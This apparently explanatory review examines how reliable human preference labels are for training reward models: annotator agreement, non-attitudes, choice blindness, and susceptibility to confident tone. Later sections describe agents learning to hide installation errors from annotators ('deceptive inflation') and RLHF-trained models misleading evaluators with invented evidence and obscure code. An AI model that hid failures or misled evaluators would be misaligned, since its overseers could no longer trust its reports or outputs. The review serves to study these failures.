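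A reward model can also match individual annotators' labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement between individuals as a practical upper bound. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 83% of annotators prefer the same one. Two annotators then agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice matches 83% of the labels. Combining labels helps for the same reason. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

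An average over enough labels can be very stable even if individuals often disagree. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, people compared different ad placements. Preferences estimated separately from random halves of the labels were almost the same, with a reliability of at least 0.966. Training data rarely have enough labels on a single pair of answers for its average to be stable. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when 30% to 70% of annotators prefer an answer, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has three to five labels per pair.

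### What agreement does not measure

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things, or because each of them chooses inconsistently. Researchers can find out which by showing the same person the same pair twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied this check to ratings of how similar two answers are, rather than to preferences. Annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, and also saw pairs of identical answers as an attention check. No repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Preferences can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people retested after three days favoured the same answer in only 68.0% of comparisons.

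Even stable and unanimous labels can be wrong. Validity is the degree to which the labels favour the answers with the higher target reward. Suppose two annotators judge pairs of answers about medicines independently, and each picks the better answer 85% of the time. They agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. Now suppose two other annotators, also judging independently, pick the more confident answer 95% of the time, and the more confident answer is the better one in 60% of pairs. They agree on 90.5% of pairs, but each is right only 59% of the time. Judging the annotators by agreement alone would therefore favour the second two, even though their labels are less valid.

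Annotators can agree often because they rely on the same cue, whether or not it is a good one. Shared instructions, similar backgrounds and selection for agreement can all have this effect. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, hired 36 experts and had the five who agreed most with the others recheck all the scores. This probably removes careless errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. Discussion has the same limitation. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, compared with about 80% on the easiest comparisons without discussion. They may have corrected each other's mistakes or merely settled on a common view.

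Measuring validity requires outside evidence of which answer is better, such as a fact check or the result of running a program. Having the same annotators evaluate the trained model doesn't provide that evidence, and Ziegler and colleagues call this practice "perilous".

A dataset can also have excellent labels for the wrong prompts. The question about taking two medicines together would have been left out of HelpSteer3-Preference, because annotators were told to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions that require knowledge from after July 2024, and requests for answers of more than 2,000 words. The dataset covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, but its coding questions are all in English. Casper and colleagues want the prompts to resemble those the finished model will receive, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model.

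Lambert considers preference data most useful when they are on-policy, which loosely means that the answers come from the policy being trained or from closely related models. Models differ in how they tend to answer, which is one reason to collect new labels in each round of training. Meta, for instance, collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, but he also says the need for them is not well documented. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models from 2024, so it is off-policy for almost anyone who uses it today.

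On-policy answers are harder to label, however, because two answers from the same policy tend to be similar. Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one came from a simpler model and the other from a person. A developer who switches to on-policy data should therefore expect agreement to fall, even if the annotators are just as careful.

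## Labels that do not record a stable preference

When a labelling interface has no option for a tie, an annotator with no opinion still has to pick an answer. The dataset stores that pick in the same form as a firm preference, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss treats the two alike. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort the responses into four kinds:

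- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.
- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view on the matter and answers only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, so it can change with the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task itself, for example when the annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.

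In the medicines example, four annotators might all choose the confident wrong answer, and so produce the same label, for different reasons. The first likes direct advice and would choose that answer again tomorrow. The second doesn't care which answer is better and clicks on one anyway. The third has just read several evasive refusals, so the directness stands out. The fourth mixes up the two buttons.

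### Two ideas from survey research and psychology

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have no stable opinion to report. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, later survey researchers explained that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give answers with no stable opinion behind them when they have never considered the question.

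The idea that people construct their preferences comes from research on decision-making, which the psychologist Paul Slovic drew on in his 1995 article "The construction of preference". People can choose A over B and then give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They also choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. Slovic concluded that people work out a preference when someone asks, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have.

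Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a reward model differently. Suppose 80% of the annotators with a genuine preference choose answer A over answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If 40% of all labels are non-attitudes, which are effectively coin flips, A wins 68% of the labels and the gap shrinks to 0.75. A still leads, and collecting more labels makes its lead easier to detect. If 40% of the labels are instead constructed preferences, and the way the interface displays the answers makes these annotators choose B 90% of the time, A's share drops to 52% and the gap nearly disappears. If half the labels are of this kind, B leads, and collecting more labels increases confidence in the wrong result.

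A preference that changes with context can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. They are concerned about labels that reflect no preference and about variation that follows the wording of a question or the order of the answers, which the reward model should not learn.

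### Different meanings of "helpful"

Annotators can also have firm preferences but judge responses on different qualities. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

Asking each annotator the same question twice can't reveal that annotators interpret a criterion differently. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "supportive", both could repeat every label in a retest and still disagree on every pair in which the more informative answer is the less supportive one.

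The remedy depends on why annotators disagree. If they understand the question the same way but have different values, a developer might train models that adapt to each user. If they understand it differently, the developer should first rewrite the instructions. Asking for separate ratings of correctness, coherence and length, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, probably helps, but annotators still have to decide how much each counts towards overall helpfulness.

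### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in existing datasets where the same person had judged the same or very similar items more than once. Widely used preference datasets rarely have such repeats, so the researchers chose PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both contain scores rather than choices between two answers. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggle to score text consistently, so comparisons may well be more stable than these data suggest.

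In PRISM, they looked for pairs of similar prompts that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 19.9%. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 54.9% of a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, so the overall rate is unclear. Many of the 136 differences may also have been justified, since more than half of these pairs dropped out once the prompt and reply had to be identical. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, which the researchers classified by hand:

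| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

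The 57% is a share of cases already selected for inconsistency, not an estimate of how many labels are non-attitudes, which the researchers say they can't give. The classification also relies on their judgement. They treated a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no plausible reason to have a preference, so all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, unsurprisingly ended up in that class. They matched cases on the prompt, the reply and the model, but the earlier conversation could differ. One person scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 and 50, but it may have followed good advice in one conversation and poor advice in the other.

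PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared similar prompts, but they had only seven pairs. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Across 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent prompts about | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average harm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
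| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences that depend on the wording. The reactor prompts fit this interpretation because one wording received clearly lower ratings on average. For the app prompts, the average hardly changed because individual increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Those annotators' ratings might have varied as much if they had seen the same prompt twice. Only the reactor pair is therefore good evidence that wording shifted ratings in one direction.

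The other four pairs differed in substance, and the researchers decided in advance which prompt was worse. In 7.9% of 392 cases, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points more harmful. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers regard such reversals as a sign of non-attitudes but concede that unusual values could also explain them.

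### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The claim most relevant to training is that inconsistent annotators change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random baseline for the same person. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

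If inconsistency were only random noise, it should not correlate with more lenient ratings. But this measure also counts differences between prompts as inconsistency. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt the same score will look more consistent than one who distinguishes mild cases from serious ones. The flipped verdicts therefore show that the choice of annotators matters, but they do not show that the remaining annotators are right.

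The researchers also didn't show an effect on reward models, and they leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve them. Such annotators look hard to screen out in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

### Choice blindness

People may not notice when a choice they have just made is switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 participants through the crowdwork platform Prolific and had each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. On four trials, after the participant had clicked on an answer, the next page presented the other answer as the one they had selected and asked for a written reason.

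Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of trials (182 of 200). Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, researchers swapped photographs of faces, and participants missed 87% of the swaps. When some of the same researchers later reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed more often, in 33% to 50% of trials.

The 91% suggests that many preferences were weakly held, because someone with a strong reason for choosing an answer would probably object to seeing the wrong one. It is not an error rate for labels, since each swap came after the participant had given the label that an ordinary project would have recorded. Wu didn't show anyone the same pair again, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those choices would have been different the next day.

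Memory is another possible explanation. The page showed only one answer, without its A or B label, so participants had to remember what they had read. The reasons they wrote suggest that many did remember something:

| What the written reason described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Neither answer specifically ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
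| The swap itself | 9.0% |

Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed it without objecting. Language models sorted the written reasons into these groups, with a manual check of the results. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. This suggests that many of the pairs were hard to tell apart, though people with firm preferences can also disagree.

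The experiment gives reason to doubt written justifications as a quality check. In about a fifth of the swapped trials, participants gave specific reasons for a choice they had not made. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Annotators who can still see both answers might do better. Wu also tested AI judges, and trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. The share of undetected swaps can't be used to estimate how corrupt real preference data are.

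### Is it just inattention?

Careless annotators could produce many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on the type of content and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently.

Research on moral choices supports part of this reply. In two studies that repeated moral scenarios, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found no significant relationship between overall response time and stability, but on the three most controversial scenarios, people took longer over answers they later changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people over at least three sessions and found that their decisions about patients were less stable when scenarios involved more trade-offs or when they found them harder, and somewhat less stable when they took longer to respond.

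These findings make inattention a poor explanation for unstable answers to hard questions. They are less relevant when someone gives the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, where carelessness seems at least as likely as the lack of an attitude. The remedy for both might be to give the label little or no weight.

Developers already have statistical models that allow for unreliable annotators or ambiguous items, and these help when the unreliability has a known form. But a developer would want to discard a label that reflects a non-attitude, ask again in a better way about a constructed preference, and repair the task that produced a measurement artifact. A single reliability score per annotator doesn't show which of these is needed.

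### If the method works, does it matter?

RLHF works well enough to be useful. People preferred the summaries and InstructGPT answers it produced, which would be unlikely if most labels were meaningless. The coin-flip calculation above helps explain this, since non-attitudes weaken the signal without reversing it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better than the other.

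They reply that averaging doesn't remove an error that many annotators make under the same conditions. Success on ordinary requests is weak evidence of success on contested ones, such as political questions where annotators may disagree about whether a reply is balanced or evasive.

When two greetings are equally good, their rewards should be equal, and coin-flip labels produce a gap close to zero. Such labels cost money but do little damage if there are enough of them. Greetings make up a large part of the non-attitudes found in PRISM, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the reactor prompts or the decisions about patients, where people were unstable on questions with serious consequences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how common such cases are in the data that companies train on, and how much they affect the finished models.

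### Checks that a collector can add

Most checks present the same question again in a slightly different way and measure how often the annotator's answer changes.

| Check | What it can detect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same pair later | Non-attitudes and careless annotators | Can't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences |
| Rewording the question without changing its meaning | Preferences that depend on wording | Someone has to judge that the versions are equivalent |
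| Reversing the order of the answers | A habit of choosing one position | Doesn't reveal why else an answer changed |
| Asking about the same value in several ways | Lack of a coherent position | The items may differ in ways that matter |
| Interviewing annotators and comparing groups | Different meanings of the same criterion | Expensive and requires specialist skills |

Repeated items are the cheapest to add. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators can't just recall their answers. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about social influence in teenagers' communication, used a similar design in which annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the same 30 again without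 access to their earlier answers.

Weak preferences are hard to distinguish from coin flips without many repeats. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Someone who flips a coin does so 50% of the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, the expected numbers of matching answers are 12.5 and 10, and the coin-flipper's count typically varies by about two. The minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator set by Ghafouri and colleagues is enough to identify a very consistent annotator, but not to reliably distinguish a weak preference from none. With 100 repeats, as in the budget example, the expected counts are 62.5 and 50, and the typical variation is about five.

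Testing the effect of rewording can require few extra labels if different annotators see different versions, but differences between the annotators may then look like effects of the wording. Having each annotator judge both versions, some days apart, avoids this but requires more labels. Even then, the collector should repeat some items word for word to learn how much people's answers change when the wording stays the same. The PluriHarms analysis lacks this comparison.

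Position effects are easy to overlook because people don't notice them in themselves. In a 1977 experiment that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason. Randomising the order of answers keeps this bias from favouring one model across a dataset. To find out which annotators have it, the collector also needs to show some people the same pair of answers in both orders.

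Another inexpensive measure is to let annotators say that they have no preference. HelpSteer2-Preference raises the concern that annotators would use this option to avoid difficult choices. To check for this, a collector could offer the option on a random part of the data and include some pairs in which one answer is obviously better. Annotators who often choose "no preference" on those pairs are probably avoiding work.

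Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators to find out whether they understand the criteria in the same way, and testing statistically whether particular items work differently in different groups. They reserve these checks for important datasets, where they would also have the same annotators relabel 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. Interviews can reveal misunderstandings that relabeling misses, since an annotator who thinks the more helpful answer is the one that sounds more certain may pass every repeat test.

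## Consistent labels that are wrong

An annotator can read carefully, give the same label a month later, agree with colleagues, and still prefer the worse answer. In the medicines example, this could happen in three ways. The annotator may not know enough pharmacology to recognise the dangerous combination. They may know enough but not see an important detail, such as an earlier message in which the user mentioned a kidney problem. Or they may believe a false claim because the answer sounds confident, when they would have caught the same mistake in a hesitant answer.

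A researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a pharmacist looking at the same screen picks the right answer, the task was too hard for the original annotator. If the annotator changes the label after reading the earlier message, the problem was missing information. If the annotator reverses the choice when both answers are rewritten in the same tone with the same facts, the tone was responsible. More than one cause can affect the same label, and time pressure makes them harder to tell apart. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who lacks the time or attention to read everything is much like someone who can't see it.

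### Mistakes that annotators miss

Measuring how often people overlook mistakes is hard because someone has to know where the mistakes are. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, solved this by planting them. They had people write a summary that answered a question about a passage, then a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people listed every problem they could find in the summaries, and they found the planted flaws only 27% of the time.

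The readers had no time limit and were asked to take long enough to catch every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. But they were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and the passages ran to as many as 3,840 tokens, or nearly 3,000 words. Some of the missed flaws may therefore have depended on text that nobody read. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people miss most critical errors even with unlimited time, which is fair with the qualification that these readers were allowed to skip text.

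Readers found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, compared with over 30% of the strongest model's. The strongest model's summaries were presumably better, but Saunders and colleagues also found that their remaining flaws were harder to point out. All of these results predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of the error rate for today's answers.

More recent studies mostly compare expert and lay judgements, without planted mistakes. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers consistently preferred explanations written by language models, although these scored lower than human-written ones on criteria derived from expert advice about health communication. The study attributes the preference to clear structure and a neutral tone, which may make an explanation seem complete. Because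 the criteria concern how an explanation communicates, the result doesn't show that readers preferred false statements.

Experts may share the preference. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked general users and therapists to rate answers written by language models and by licensed therapists, and the models' answers received higher ratings on every quality. Yet the participants strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. Either the models wrote better answers, or their style appealed to professionals as much as to everyone else. The ratings alone don't show which, and a study of whether the advice helped anyone would be more informative.

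### What the annotator cannot see

The standard example of missing information is a simulated robotic hand that moved in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They did not change the annotators or the learning algorithm.

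Language models increasingly do work that users can't see. A chatbot may read several web pages before answering, and the user who clicks thumbs-up has usually read none of them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

Their account starts with a sequence of events s, such as everything an agent does while installing software. It has a target reward G(s), but the annotator sees only part of it, an observation o. From o, the annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the sequence by its expected reward under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this estimate G_obs(s). It can be wrong in either direction:

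- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaged over everything a policy does, its target reward is J, its apparent reward is J_obs, and the annotator's overestimation and underestimation errors are E⁺ and E⁻. When the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that is best by the target reward and define two failures, neither of which requires intent. In deceptive inflation, E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the best policy, so the policy looks better by making the annotator overestimate it. In overjustification, E⁻ and J are both lower, so the annotator underestimates the policy less but the policy earns less target reward.

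One of their examples is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. The annotator sees only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6, a failed one −2, and skipping it 0. Hiding errors subtracts 1 whether or not the installation works, and it works half the time. A success message looks the same whether or not errors were hidden, and the annotator assumes they weren't. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped CUDA or hid a failure, and the annotator thinks a hidden failure is only 10% likely. The annotator therefore values an empty log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, much higher than the −2 for a visible error.

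| What the agent does | Average target reward (J) | Average apparent reward (J_obs) | Average overestimation (E⁺) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Installs it normally | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 2.85 | 1.85 |

RLHF picks the last option, which is a case of deceptive inflation. If the annotator thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely, they would rate an empty log below an error message, and RLHF would pick the normal installation instead.

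But suspicion can cause overjustification. In a companion example, a normal installation of another package prints nothing when it succeeds, and an annotator who assumes that no output means the agent did nothing gives it too little credit. The agent then learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, although the annotator would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't look best to the annotator. The gap between apparent and target reward, J_obs − J, always equals E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its gap is larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

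The proof assumes an annotator who doesn't know how the policy behaves. An annotator who knew exactly how often the policy hid failures, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it suggests that telling annotators about tricks developers have already found could help.

Developers could also model what annotators believe and correct for it. In four tests with simulated annotators, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. The correction fails when the labels lack the necessary information. For example, a success message looks the same with or without hidden errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much worse the annotator would consider the version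 with errors. With real people, developers would also have to learn what each annotator believes.

Annotators may have to judge a response before its consequences are known. Advice about which product to buy, for example, may look excellent until the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) reports that feedback given right after such advice often misrepresents how useful the advice turned out to be, and that training on this feedback systematically drives models away from users' goals. It proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. This can help only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

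### Approval won by tone and argument

A confident answer can mislead annotators even when they have everything they need to judge it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The crowdworkers were clearly paying attention. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well on which answers contained errors, with chance-corrected agreement ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

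One group marked whether each of 900 answers contained any of ten types of error, and another rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the user's request did. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn to penalize wrong answers less than refusals.

Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in normal ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more.

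This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.68 that the study found between assertiveness and perceived quality, since good answers might deserve more confidence. Its main weakness is that the researchers used their own labels as the standard. The study also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. That fits the idea that training amplifies the bias, but the models differed in many other ways. Raters can also favor answers for being long or agreeing with the user's views, even when those answers are no better.

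Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same model before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

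For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena and one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was simply whether the code passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. In all three settings, accuracy barely changed but approval rose:

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
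|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain it, because the readers used their full three minutes on arguments from both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the model's wrong arguments were less often self-contradictory and included more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, but more of them passed the tests the students wrote.

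The cause of this is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the prompts and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style.

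When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, they gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then shortened the passages and withheld them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They didn't test whether the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning caused this difference. They also didn't repeat the other two settings or the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on information was deliberate, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen whole stories either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the restriction.

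The human results still show that a model can produce wrong answers that fool attentive people who have the passage in front of them, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF leads to such answers. By the substitution test, much of the fault in the question task lies in the limited text given to the reward model and the policy, since giving both the full text would have made correctness easier to learn. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

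### Why more annotators may not help

A common response to unreliable labels is to collect several per pair and keep the majority's choice. This works if annotators make different mistakes. If five people each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 people, it is right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that the mistakes cluster. On three-quarters of pairs, each annotator is right 90% of the time. On the rest, the worse answer is so persuasive that each annotator is right only 10% of the time. An individual is still right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but the majority does much worse than before:

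| Annotators per pair | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

More votes can't raise the figure above 75%, because the majority is wrong on nearly all the persuasive pairs. On those pairs, using five annotators instead of one raises the share of wrong labels from 90% to 99%. Voting also removes the few correct labels that might have helped the developers notice the problem. If one annotator out of five looks up the interaction between the medicines and prefers the warning, the other four outvote that person. The rule used for HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three closest of five scores, would discard the careful annotator's score as an outlier. Developers wouldn't notice the problem from agreement rates either, since two annotators agree on 82% of pairs when they share mistakes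 in this way and only 58% when their mistakes are independent.

Annotators do seem to share some of their mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' study, each answer normally had four sets of error labels. The researchers took the most common verdict, but this still understated factual errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people. Instructions can also lead annotators to make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who come to prefer evasive answers because they were told to look for text that satisfies certain constraints.

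Majority voting among evaluators can reduce errors or increase them, as results for the specialised reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrate. A single evaluator approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and evaluators judged independently, a majority of five would have approved 33% before RLHF and 77% after. These majority figures are rough because real answers vary in how convincing they are, but voting generally increases errors once most evaluators are wrong.

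### Experts, more time and AI-written critiques

Experts should help when a task is too hard for other people, provided they are experts in that task. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English scored 68.5%, no better than the 69.0% of those who didn't. Local students in a pilot scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Buyers of preference data who pay extra for experts should therefore test them on items with known answers.

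Some tasks have no known answers. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three specialists each make 1,050 judgements about supportive conversations. They mostly agreed, but disagreed often enough that the paper warns against treating expert labels as the truth. An expert who sees only the log of the CUDA installation is also as likely to miss a hidden error as anyone else with the same beliefs about the agent.

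Evidence for giving people more time is mostly indirect. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently answer the questions. However, Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their own evaluators would be misled less if they had more time. The readers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had as long as they wanted and still missed 73% of the planted flaws. More time probably helps only if people use it to check claims against the source, which annotators paid per label have little reason to do.

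AI-written critiques have the clearest measured benefit. Saunders and colleagues showed some of their readers eight criticisms of each summary, written by a language model:

| Result | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

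The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether readers' criticisms were valid. The share of valid criticisms hardly fell, so the critiques helped readers without making them noticeably less discerning. But readers still missed over half the planted flaws, and most of the additional criticisms concerned minor problems. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise some flawed answers but not explain what was wrong with them.

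In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", so such errors do get into the data companies use. But the models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Reviewers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

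How developers present AI assistance affects people's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance. When they saw the model's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the claims that the model got wrong. Showing them only search results, or a debate between two positions, did not change their accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored this material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that people may defer to an assistant that gives an answer with a persuasive explanation.

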